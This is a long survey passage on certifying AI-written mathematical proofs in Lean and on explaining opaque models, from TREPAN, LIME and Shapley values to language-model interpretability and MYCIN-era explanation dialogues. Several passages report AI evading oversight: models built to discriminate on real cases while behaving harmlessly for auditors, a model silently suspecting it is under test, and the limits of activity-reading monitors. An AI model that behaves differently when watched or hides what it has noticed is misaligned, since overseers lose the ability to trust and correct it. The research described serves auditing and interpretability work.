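By 2026 AI systems were using Lean, a programming language for mathematics, to write proofs of famous open problems. A small program called the kernel checks each step of a Lean proof, so readers do not have to trust the author, whether human or AI. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 families of problems, which Xie (2026) surveys in *What the Machine Invented*. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said it was providing Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more.

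One of the results was a proof of the unique games conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Roughly, the conjecture is that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation will do, as Quanta Magazine explains in *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). In a unique game, each constraint links two variables, and choosing a value for one leaves exactly one acceptable value for the other. More precisely, the conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish games where nearly all the constraints can hold together from games where hardly any can, so almost certainly no fast algorithm can do it.

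The Lean version established that the theorem is true, provided its Lean statement expresses the conjecture correctly. Gasarch (2026) warns in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that Lean might verify a different theorem from the one people intended. The checks on a later proof show how people can guard against this. In November the number theorist Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper, only 17 million lines of Lean code.

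A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof after confirming four things:

- The Lean statement of the hypothesis is correct.
- The code compiles.
- The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
- Several independent checkers accept the proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Without this check, an author could assume the conclusion by adding it as an extra axiom. One independent checker finished checking the entire proof in less than half an hour.

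Programs could do everything except decide whether the statement was correct. Experts had already examined the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, but newer subjects may have no such library. For *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026), Claude had to write the basic definitions as well as the proof in Lean, and the paper warns that these definitions could contain errors even after human inspection.

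Some results allow a simpler certificate. *A Machine-Checked Proof that Gardam's Ã₂ Lattice Does Not Have Unique Products* (2026) concerns a group, which is a set of elements with a form of multiplication. To show that the group lacks "unique products", one can give two finite sets of its elements such that every product of an element from the first set and an element from the second arises in at least two ways. The paper gives an explicit pair of such sets, with certificates that a program can check without using Lean.

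### What people still had to understand

After the Lean check, people who wanted to understand the unique games proof still had a lot of work to do. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of OpenAI's new proofs had yet been understood by any human. He also published the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

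The proof relies on a strange new code (a way of representing information) and a test that adds noise to it. Moshkovitz wanted to know how reliably the test accepts and rejects what it should. She asked OpenAI's model Astra, which pieced together an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. She also objected that the paper used earlier work without discussing why that work could be used here despite known impossibility results. An expert asks this early on, because the answer shows where the new idea is. The kernel can check the proof without this explanation, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on it.

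Others tried to make the proofs easier to read. Gasarch reports that his co-blogger Lance Fortnow had Claude write a clearer version of the unique games paper. In *oai-math-revised* (2026), Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help revise OpenAI's papers and complete their citations. Xie used AI to extract the main new devices from 38 families of results, including unique games, and compare them with earlier work. This can lead to new mathematics, and Xie reports using a lemma about three-layer circuits from another of the proofs to get a result for circuits with any fixed number of layers, three or more. By late October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* was describing such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", and the company had asked outside experts to organize groups to study its latest results.

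Anyone rewriting a paper also has to check its argument, because Lean may have verified a different one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, a short proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative at *x* = 0. When they asked an OpenAI model to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the corrected proof.

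They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, whereas the closest Lean theorem requires five, which makes it weaker, and is proved differently. They do not say that the paper's argument is wrong, but they do say that a correct Lean proof is no evidence about whether the written proof is correct. That goes a little too far, because a Lean version that follows a paper closely is some evidence for the paper, though a reader cannot rely on it for a particular step without comparing the two.

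Translating a proof closely can also lead to corrections in the original. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to formalize an important theorem in quantum complexity, producing 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days. In the process, they corrected side conditions and intermediate error bounds in the published proof.

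### A video from every author

In response to AI-written research, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference, required each paper submitted for 2027 to have a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explained it. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should cover the problem, why the results are interesting, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. Authors could use AI to prepare slides, but one of them had to give the talk and appear on screen.

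The committee explains in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* that AI had made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. It expected more submissions, and more mediocre ones. It also worried that authors would be unable to answer basic questions at their talks, since the conference is partly meant for researchers to learn from each other. The video was mainly meant to ensure that authors understood their results and could present them. The two previous conferences each received about 800 submissions, and STOC listed 1,665 for 2027, even with a limit of five per author.

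The committee said that reviewers would still mainly be judging the paper, but the later instructions allow them to reject a paper because its recorded talk is poor, without considering its technical merits. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, raises the concern that judging papers by their videos will hurt authors who are not native English speakers. A recorded talk also cannot show how an author would handle an unexpected question, which was one of the committee's worries.

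### What to put in a certificate

A certificate must contain the exact claim, in terms whose definitions its reader has accepted, and identify the facts and rules the claim depends on. It also needs enough steps for the checker to fill the remaining gaps without a search. For a refused loan, the certificate must contain the record that the bank's auditing program already needs, plus the source of the salary figure. The program can repeat the comparison with the limit.

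The author can leave out how it found the result, what it tried first, why it chose each step, and any step the checker can reconstruct with little computation. Leaving out more shortens the certificate, but checking it can then take days of computation, as with the 68-gigabyte version of the Pythagorean proof.

A person may be unable to tell from a correct certificate whether the result is useful to her. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which implies that no algorithm for satisfiability problems can be dramatically faster than exhaustive search in the worst case. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider found that the Lean statement correctly expressed the intended result, though with a weaker bound than the one in OpenAI's paper. He also calculated, though OpenAI's paper had not mentioned it, that the new algorithm is itself an exhaustive search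 for every problem with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every problem that could fit in a computer's memory.

The bank's certificates would similarly leave out the justification for its salary limit, so the bank should store it alongside them.

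## Explaining a learned model that keeps no readable record

The bank can store a justification for its 1500 limit because somebody once chose that limit for a reason. Suppose the bank replaces its rules with a neural network trained on past loans. Training makes many small changes to the network's weights, each meant to bring its scores closer to the loans' actual outcomes. If an auditor asks why a certain weight is 0.41, the only answer is that this value helped to reduce the error.

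The network does have a trace. For each applicant it multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple function and repeats this, layer by layer, until it reaches a score. The bank could save all these numbers, and its auditing program could repeat the arithmetic to confirm the score. That record would be complete and perfectly faithful, but a loan officer could not use it. MYCIN could translate its trace into English because its developers had built the rules from functions with agreed meanings, whereas a value of 0.83 for unit 212 in the third layer has no agreed meaning.

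Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that a learning machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" (quoted in Bau, 2024, *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*). Bau explains that from the mid-1980s, some researchers kept to models that people can read, such as decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple tests. Others trained neural networks and then tried to work out what the networks had learned. That work became more urgent in 2012, when a deep neural network called AlexNet easily beat its competitors at recognizing objects in images.

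### Copying a network into a decision tree

Craven and Shavlik combined the two approaches in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996). They trained a network, then used a program called TREPAN to build a decision tree that gives the same answers. TREPAN only runs cases through the network and doesn't use its weights, so it also works on other kinds of opaque model.

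1. TREPAN replaces the label of every training example with the network's answer, because the aim is to copy the network, mistakes included.
2. It starts with a tree that has no tests and repeatedly extends the branch where the tree and the network disagree most often. It measures this as the share of all cases that reach the branch, multiplied by the share of those that the tree gets wrong.
3. To choose the next test for that branch, it considers at least 1,000 examples. If too few real ones reach the branch, it makes up more that pass all the earlier tests and runs them through the network.
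4. It stops extending a branch when the network almost certainly gives every case there the same answer. It stops altogether at 15 tests, so that people can still read the tree.

The made-up examples solve a common problem with decision trees. An ordinary tree-learning program has fewer examples to work with as it moves down the tree, so it often chooses the lowest tests badly. TREPAN also allows tests that require at least two of three conditions, such as a sufficient salary, a clean record and five years in the same job. One such test replaces three combinations of ordinary tests.

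Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN's trees with the networks and with trees that the standard program C4.5 learned directly from the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
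| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

Fidelity here is the percentage of new cases on which the tree and the network agree. At 85.7 per cent, they disagree on one case in seven. A bank that explained its refusals with such a tree would sometimes give reasons for a decision the network had not made. Even where the two agree, they may have reached the answer differently.

The evidence that people can understand the trees is also indirect, because Craven and Shavlik counted tests and symbols and did not ask anyone to read a tree. On protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's tree had 10 tests and C4.5's had 155, so TREPAN's must be easier to read. On the other three tasks, TREPAN's trees had fewer tests but slightly to considerably more symbols, because each "at least two of these" test lists several conditions. In a later study, *Understanding Time-Series Networks*, TREPAN produced a tree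 that predicted the dollar-German mark exchange rate as accurately as the network it came from.

### DARPA's programme, 2016 to 2021

Twenty years after TREPAN, opaque models were in wide use, and the US military wanted its analysts and operators to be able to work with them. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective contractors, Gunning (2016) divided the work into explainable models, interfaces that present explanations, and the psychology of explanation. In May 2017, eleven teams began building systems and a twelfth began studying the psychology.

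*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes a programme meant to help users understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage AI systems. A typical system of the time might label a picture "cat" with a probability of 0.93. The planned systems would add that the animal had fur, whiskers and claws, and would help the user learn when to expect mistakes. The teams could change a deep network so that it learned more explainable features, use a type of model that people can read, or experiment on a finished model from outside, as TREPAN does. According to *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), the programme in practice concentrated largely on explaining single decisions of deep networks and on post hoc explanation.

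DARPA insisted on testing explanations with people. It planned to compare users who received an explanation for every decision with users who received partial explanations or none, and with users of a standard system that could not explain itself. Turek reports 12,700 participants in all in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, slides from the programme's last year. People preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved their work only if the task was hard enough for them to need help. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, and could get in the way when they took too much effort to interpret. The slides do not give the size of these effects.

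One of the clearest gains came from giving explanations to a program. A team at Berkeley built algorithms that show which parts of an image a classifier relied on. It then used them to compare the evidence behind each decision with the evidence the classifier had used in training, and to correct the decision if the two did not match. Accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on birds, and by 1.4 percentage points on dogs and on aircraft.

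*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports that one of the eleven teams found explanations had to be highly tailored to the situation. The team also found that many agents that had learned by trial and error seemed to perform well but were too brittle to be usefully explained. Participants formed "fantastically wrong" mental models of the AI and often held on to them. The programme also produced software, including a toolkit for image models. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* reports that the company continued to develop the toolkit for the Defense Department.

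### One refused loan, explained three ways

Three methods for experimenting on a finished model from outside became especially common. A loan model with only two inputs shows how they differ. The bank approves any application that scores at least 0.5.

| | No clean record | Clean record |
|---|---|---|
| **Low income** | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **Sufficient income** | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The applicant has a clean record but a low income, so she scores 0.4 and the bank refuses her. In this model, the effect of income depends on the record. Sufficient income adds 0.5 to the score of somebody with a clean record and 0.3 to the score of somebody without one.

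**LIME** fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). It makes altered copies of the case, runs them through the network and gives each copy a weight, which is higher the more it resembles the original. It then looks for the simple model that minimizes

sum of [weight × (network's score − simple model's score)²] + a penalty for complexity

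The simple model is usually a weighted sum of a few inputs. For the refused applicant there are only three possible altered copies. Suppose LIME halves the weight for each input that differs from hers. The best fit is then

score ≈ 0.156 + 0.267 (if the record is clean) + 0.433 (if the income is sufficient)

So both inputs matter to applicants like her, and income matters more. The fit gives her 0.42 instead of 0.40, because no weighted sum can reproduce a model in which one input's effect depends on the other. The result also depends on how quickly the weights fall. The two figures would be 0.3 and 0.4 if all four cases counted equally, and 0.2 and 0.5 if LIME used only the closest copies. Somebody has to choose how wide an area to cover, and an applicant who sees only the result can't tell what they chose.

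Lloyd Shapley introduced **Shapley values** in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group has earned together. Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) made them popular for explaining AI models. The method starts from a baseline, another applicant used for comparison. It changes the baseline's inputs to the real applicant's one at a time, records how much each change moves the score, and averages each input's effect over every possible order.

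A model outputs 0.9 for an approved applicant with a sufficient income and a clean record, and 0.2 for a baseline applicant with neither. Starting from the baseline, changing income first adds 0.3, and then changing the record adds 0.4. Changing the record first adds 0.2, and then changing income adds 0.5. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders gives 0.4 for income and 0.3 for the record, which together account for the whole difference of 0.7.

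With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations to try, so software usually estimates the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's procedure produces them if it weights the altered copies in one particular way.

For the refused applicant, the values depend on the baseline:

| Baseline | Credit to her record | Credit to her income | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (0.2) | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
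| Sufficient income only (0.5) | +0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Both (0.9) | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Every row is correct. The top row explains why she scored higher than somebody with neither advantage, and the bottom row explains why she scored lower than somebody with both. These are contrastive questions, and the baseline is what Miller calls the foil, so the choice of baseline determines which question the explanation answers. If an applicant wants to know why the bank refused her and is given the top row, she will learn that her record helped and that her income made no difference. She could easily conclude that earning more would not help.

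Many tools average over a sample of past applicants instead of choosing one person for comparison. If all four types were equally common, the average score would be 0.5, and she would get +0.125 for her record and −0.225 for her income. That answers a fourth question, why she scored below average. The answer will change if the bank starts attracting richer applicants, even if the model stays the same.

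**Counterfactual search** looks for the smallest change that would alter the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Their method searches for a case that minimizes

λ × (its score − the desired score)² + its distance from the real case

and increases λ until the score is close enough to the desired one. It divides the change in each input by how much that input usually varies, so that 300 more in salary and 300 more days in a job don't count as equal. In the small model no search is necessary. Raising her income takes the score to 0.9, while losing her clean record would take it to 0.2, so the counterfactual names income. This is what she needs if she wants to apply again.

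With more inputs, several changes may be equally small, and the search cannot identify which of them she can actually make. It also does not account for how changing one input in real life may change others. A better-paid job might raise her salary but reset her years with the same employer, which the model may count against her.

All three methods run artificial cases through the model, as TREPAN did. If a method varies each input separately, it may test the model on a 20-year-old with thirty years in the same job, a case unlike any in its training data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a dishonest developer can exploit this. They built models that discriminated by race on real cases but switched to a harmless rule when a case looked artificial, so the explanations often pointed to the harmless rule. An outside auditor would therefore also need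 to examine how the model treats real applicants.

### Saliency maps that ignore the model

For images, feature attributions are usually shown as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. A map that highlights the bird in a picture of a bird looks right even if it has only outlined the most prominent object.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether a saliency map explains a trained network's decisions. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and redrew the map after each step. This erased everything the network had learned, so a map that explained its decisions should have changed completely. In another test, they trained a network on images with randomly assigned labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

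Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, barely changed when the researchers randomized the model's higher layers. Some of the maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any learning. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, so the result does not discredit saliency maps in general.

Yona and Greenfeld replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that some of these failures may be due to the images. If the object is the only thing in the picture, a good map of a trained network and a map of a random one may both highlight it. They built simple tasks to test whether the images or the saliency methods were responsible, and found that the choice of task could have produced some of the original conclusions. Binder and colleagues (2023) added that the test does not fully erase a network's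 behaviour, since units that were very active before the layers above them changed will probably still influence the output. They also found that uninformative maps can score well on the test, which makes sense because random noise changes every time.

Failing the test is therefore a reason to doubt a map, but passing it is not enough to recommend one. The test also shows that people cannot judge a map's fidelity by looking at it, since the maps that failed had become popular because they looked convincing.

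### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that it is a mistake to rely on post hoc explanations of black box models for important decisions. Such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, she says, because if it matched the model in every case, people could use it in place of the model. She concludes that developers should build models that people can read.

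This is a strong argument against explanations that imitate the model, such as TREPAN's trees and LIME's weighted sums. It has less force against counterfactuals, which do not imitate the model. The bank can check "With a sufficient income you would have scored 0.9" by running the model once. Even a true counterfactual describes only one case, though, and can leave out a great deal.

Rudin's other main claim is that readable models need not be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful columns such as age and income. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts used to estimate the risk of reoffending. She and her colleagues found three rules that predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. They predict rearrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. These rules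 may still be unfair, for instance because they treat young men more harshly than young women, but anyone, including a defendant, can read them and see what to dispute.

She also criticized a graph from DARPA's announcement that showed explainability falling as performance rises from decision trees to deep learning. The graph had no data behind it, and Gunning and Aha themselves call it "notional". The 1996 results include some data on this, which support both sides. The networks were more accurate than C4.5's trees on all four tasks, by 3.0 to 13.5 points. But TREPAN's trees, which are also readable, came within 1.4 to 3.0 points of the networks. Much of the gap was therefore due to how C4.5 learned its trees, not to a limit on what a small tree can express.

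The usual reply is that the claim covers only some kinds of data. Bau notes that from the late 1990s, as data grew, readable methods did not keep up with more opaque ones. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, but nobody has a readable model that can write a letter or a program as well as a large language model. Readability also has limits, because a tree with 155 tests is hardly more useful to a loan officer than a network. A bank with twenty columns of financial data should probably try a readable model first. The small loan model above is already readable, since anybody can read the answer directly from its four scores.

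### Describing a network's activity in words

To explain language models, researchers examined the numbers inside the network. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Each neuron is a single unit whose activity rises and falls as the model reads.

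1. GPT-4 received short texts marked with the neuron's activity on each word, and wrote a description such as "references to movies, characters and entertainment".
2. GPT-4 then received only the description and some other text, and predicted how active the neuron would be on each word.
3. The researchers scored the description by how closely the predictions matched the neuron's real activity.

This procedure measures fidelity separately from plausibility, because a description that sounds good but predicts nothing gets a low score. But a high score shows only that the description captures when the neuron is active, not how that activity affects the model's answer.

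Most descriptions scored badly. Cammarata, who started the project, recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that it found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Many researchers attributed such results to networks packing unrelated concepts into the same neuron to save space. They trained sparse autoencoders, additional networks meant to separate a model's activity into cleaner features.

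Cammarata now thinks this was largely an error. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons have one main job and that only 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. These figures are not directly comparable with 1.7 per cent, because the model, tools and definition of success have all changed, and he notes that the 90 per cent depends on what counts as a single job. Even so, the difference is too large for researchers to keep treating the 2023 result as a fact about language models in general.

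Anthropic's researchers have trained models to describe the whole pattern of activity at one point in a text. The method, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe, uses two modified copies of the model under study. One receives the activity as a list of numbers and writes a description. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training rewards both for a close match, measured as

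share explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean)

A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and always guessing the average pattern would score 0. Before this training, the researchers trained both copies on ordinary summaries of the text, which produced scores of 0.3 to 0.4. The finished systems scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The score does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could in theory have developed a private code. The researchers tested for this by rephrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so it evidently depended mostly on the meaning of the words.

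The descriptions helped researchers track down faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Its descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, as if the user were a Russian speaker writing in English. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

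In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum equal to 491. The model's output gave 491, with no mention of the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before using the calculator, and a separate method of tracing cause and effect inside the network supported this.

However, the descriptions contain many false statements. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. The rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstruction score rose. General themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred from one word to the next were more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check these claims because they had the text. Nobody can check claims about what the model "believes" in the same way, and the errors in the checkable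 claims are a reason to doubt them. Editing a description can provide some evidence about such claims. When the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of the model planning a rhyme and fed the difference back into the network, the rhyme changed accordingly about half the time.

A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that a model's activity points towards at each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report an improved version in *Circuits Updates* that more reliably detects intermediate steps in the model's reasoning. A list of words can express less than a paragraph, but it comes from a fixed calculation rather than a language model that might make something up.

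### People, graders and auditing agents as readers

These tools have changed what the laboratories are trying to do. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where it could measure progress. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so a person or program that reads only the written reasoning will miss more of what goes on.

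Researchers read the descriptions when they investigate something odd, like the answers in Russian. But a model produces a new pattern of activity with every word, far more than people could read, so programs do most of the reading. In the OpenAI project, GPT-4 read the descriptions, and its predictions determined the score. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons partly from automated descriptions. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

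Anthropic's researchers also used a language model as a grader, to find out how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. The grader read descriptions from 50 random points in each conversation and flagged the conversation if any of them mentioned a test. Under this rule, a grader that wrongly flagged one description in a hundred, independently, would flag about 40 per cent of harmless conversations. In practice it flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing tests.

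The researchers also gave descriptions to AI agents trying to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without seeing the data that had caused the problem. An agent can treat a description as a lead and test it with another method, so a false detail does less harm than it would in a final report.

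A monitor that watches a model at work has less opportunity to do this. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that put internal activity into words, but that the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

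## Explaining by dialogue and correction

An auditing agent that doubts a description of a model's activity can test it with another method, but a loan officer usually has only what is on his screen. If he sees that an explanation relies on the wrong salary or uses a term he doesn't understand, he needs to be able to tell the system and get a useful response.

An exchange like this needs a memory of what has been said and a way to accept corrections. Unlike a good single answer, it also needs a model of what the officer seems to know, believe and want, and a rule for who speaks when.

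In a MYCIN consultation, the program asked questions and the physician answered them. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* explains that the developers chose this design largely to avoid having to interpret ordinary English, since specific questions generally got one- or two-word answers. But a physician who already knew the crucial fact had to wait until MYCIN asked about it, and on a busy computer a consultation could have taken as long as an hour.

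### How an expert repaired MYCIN

Randall Davis's TEIRESIAS let an expert use MYCIN's explanations to correct its knowledge. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, reproduces a session from December 1975. MYCIN has concluded that a patient's bloodstream infection comes from *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert replies that *Pseudomonas* is wrong and that two other bacteria are missing. TEIRESIAS offers to guide the search for the fault:

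1. It displays Rule 184, which gives evidence of 0.3 for *Pseudomonas* if the organism is a gram-negative, facultative rod of unknown category. The expert accepts the rule but answers that it should not have applied, because MYCIN should have known the category.
2. TEIRESIAS asks which category, and the expert answers Enterobacteriaceae.
3. It displays the two rules that could have led to this category, and marks the condition that failed in each. The expert answers that both rules are correct and that neither should have applied to this patient.
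4. A rule must therefore be missing, so TEIRESIAS asks for one that would give this category for this patient.

Davis points out that this last request is much easier to answer than "What should I know about the patient?". The expert has the case, the program's reasoning and the mistake in front of him, which helps him state something he may never have put into words.

An expert types a rule into TEIRESIAS in English: if the infection is in the bloodstream and the sample came from a normally sterile site, there is evidence of 0.8 for the Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS looks for keywords instead of analysing the grammar, and it wrongly turns the two conditions into four, including one that the patient caught the infection in hospital. It then translates its version back into English, so the expert sees the mistakes and corrects them.

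TEIRESIAS also compares the new rule with a statistical summary of MYCIN's existing rules about categories. Most of those that mention the site and the infection also mention where the organism entered the body, so TEIRESIAS suggests adding this condition and fills in this patient's answer, the gut. The expert accepts this suggestion but rejects another. TEIRESIAS prompts him to explain why he wrote the rule, stores his answer and runs the consultation again. The one new rule corrects all three errors, because Rule 184 no longer applies and another rule, which needed the category, now does.

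The session is a demonstration rather than a trial. Davis created the fault by deleting a rule, and TEIRESIAS lists "Dr. Davis" as the author of the new one, so the expert was apparently the program's designer. A physician might have been less sure that every existing rule was correct. The condition about the gut is also questionable. TEIRESIAS proposed it because other rules followed that pattern, not for any medical reason, and rerunning one consultation could not show whether it made the rule too narrow for other patients.

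The Critic, which Smith and colleagues described in 1985, could do more of this search by itself because it had a justification for the rule. TEIRESIAS had only the trace, so it needed the expert's judgement at every step. It was also designed on the assumption that the fault lay in MYCIN's knowledge, not in its method of reasoning. An expert who disagreed with a result but could find no wrong step could report this, but only as a last resort.

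### Commenting on the physician's own plan

With a critiquing system, the physician proposes a plan and the system comments on it. Perry Miller's *Medical Plan-Analysis* (1983) describes one such system, ATTENDING, which critiqued plans for anaesthesia. Miller objected that systems that work out their own decision end up trying to tell physicians how to practise medicine. At the time, teachers were using ATTENDING experimentally with trainee anaesthetists.

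*Critiquing* (Gertner, 1996) describes how ATTENDING stored the choices in an anaesthetic plan as a network, with links to information about how the patient's other illnesses affected each choice. It followed the physician's plan through the network, assessed the risks and wrote a commentary that approved the acceptable choices and discussed alternatives to the others. This approach suits a subject like anaesthesia, where several plans may be reasonable and the choice can depend on the physician's experience.

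ONCOCIN, a successor to MYCIN, advised physicians on chemotherapy. They could enter information in almost any order on a screen that looked like their usual paper form, but ONCOCIN then recommended a dose and asked them to justify even small changes, such as rounding to a convenient pill size. After physicians complained, the developers gave each drug a range within which changes needed no justification. They also began work on a critiquing version, which would comment on the physician's own plan and give advice only on request.

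The timing of questions mattered too. At first, when ONCOCIN needed a fact that was not on the usual form, it interrupted the physician to ask. Physicians found this annoying, so the developers moved these questions to a later part of the form and let physicians skip them.

A program needs information about a plan's purpose to criticize it. In *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records* (1991), Johan van der Lei compares this to a physician reviewing another physician's treatment and having to reconstruct the reasoning behind it. His program HyperCritic commented on how general practitioners treated high blood pressure, using only their computer records. This saved the doctors time, but if they had not written down a reason, the program had no way to get it from them.

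Gertner's system, TraumaTIQ, inferred the purpose of each of a physician's orders while an emergency team treated an injured patient. A nurse entered the orders, and TraumaTIQ compared the physician's apparent plan with an expert system's. It commented only on differences that seemed important. In Gertner's example, a resident orders a CT scan to find the source of bleeding in the abdomen. An adviser who recognizes his purpose can tell him that an X-ray would give the same information faster, in time for him to cancel the scan.

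Gertner compared TraumaTIQ's comments on 97 real treatment plans with those of three trauma experts. TraumaTIQ did better on the problems that experts agreed about, making 70.27 per cent of the comments that at least two experts made and 48.3 per cent of those that only one made. Neither figure counts comments that only TraumaTIQ made. These matter in an emergency room, where each needless comment takes attention from the patient.

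### Planning an explanation to allow for "huh?"

A system that fills in templates has no record of what each part of an explanation was meant to achieve. If the user doesn't understand, it can only print the same text again. Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, solved this by having the system plan its text. The system starts with a goal, such as persuading the user to make a change, and chooses strategies to reach it, like giving a reason, defining a term or offering an example. It records the goals, the strategies and any assumptions it made.

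Their program advised users on improving LISP code. In one exchange, it recommends replacing the command SETQ with SETF because SETF can also assign a value to a "generalized variable", which it defines. The user then asks what a generalized variable is. Because the program keeps a record of its explanations, it finds that it has already defined the term and gives examples instead of repeating the definition. If the user types only "huh?", the program can look for an assumption that may have been wrong, such as that the user knew a certain term, or try a strategy it has not used yet.

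The record also helps the system interpret ambiguous questions. "Why?" could mean "Why is SETF better?" or "Why are you trying to make my program easier to maintain?" If the user asked for easier maintenance at the start, she probably means the first.

This method reduces the need for an accurate model of the user. Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype depended on a rating of the user's expertise, whereas Moore and Swartout's system could recover from a wrong initial guess about the user. But developers had to supply all the explanation strategies, and the 1989 paper supports the method with sample dialogues, not a trial.

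The system still had to work out which part of an explanation a question referred to. In *Pointing*, Moore and Swartout (1990) let users point to the part they meant, which avoids many problems of interpreting words like "that". MYCIN's numbered lines had served a similar purpose. *Generating Interactive Explanations* describes a system that plans the content of an explanation separately from the dialogue, so that a user can interrupt with a question, get an answer and then hear the rest.

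### Changing the listener's beliefs as little as possible

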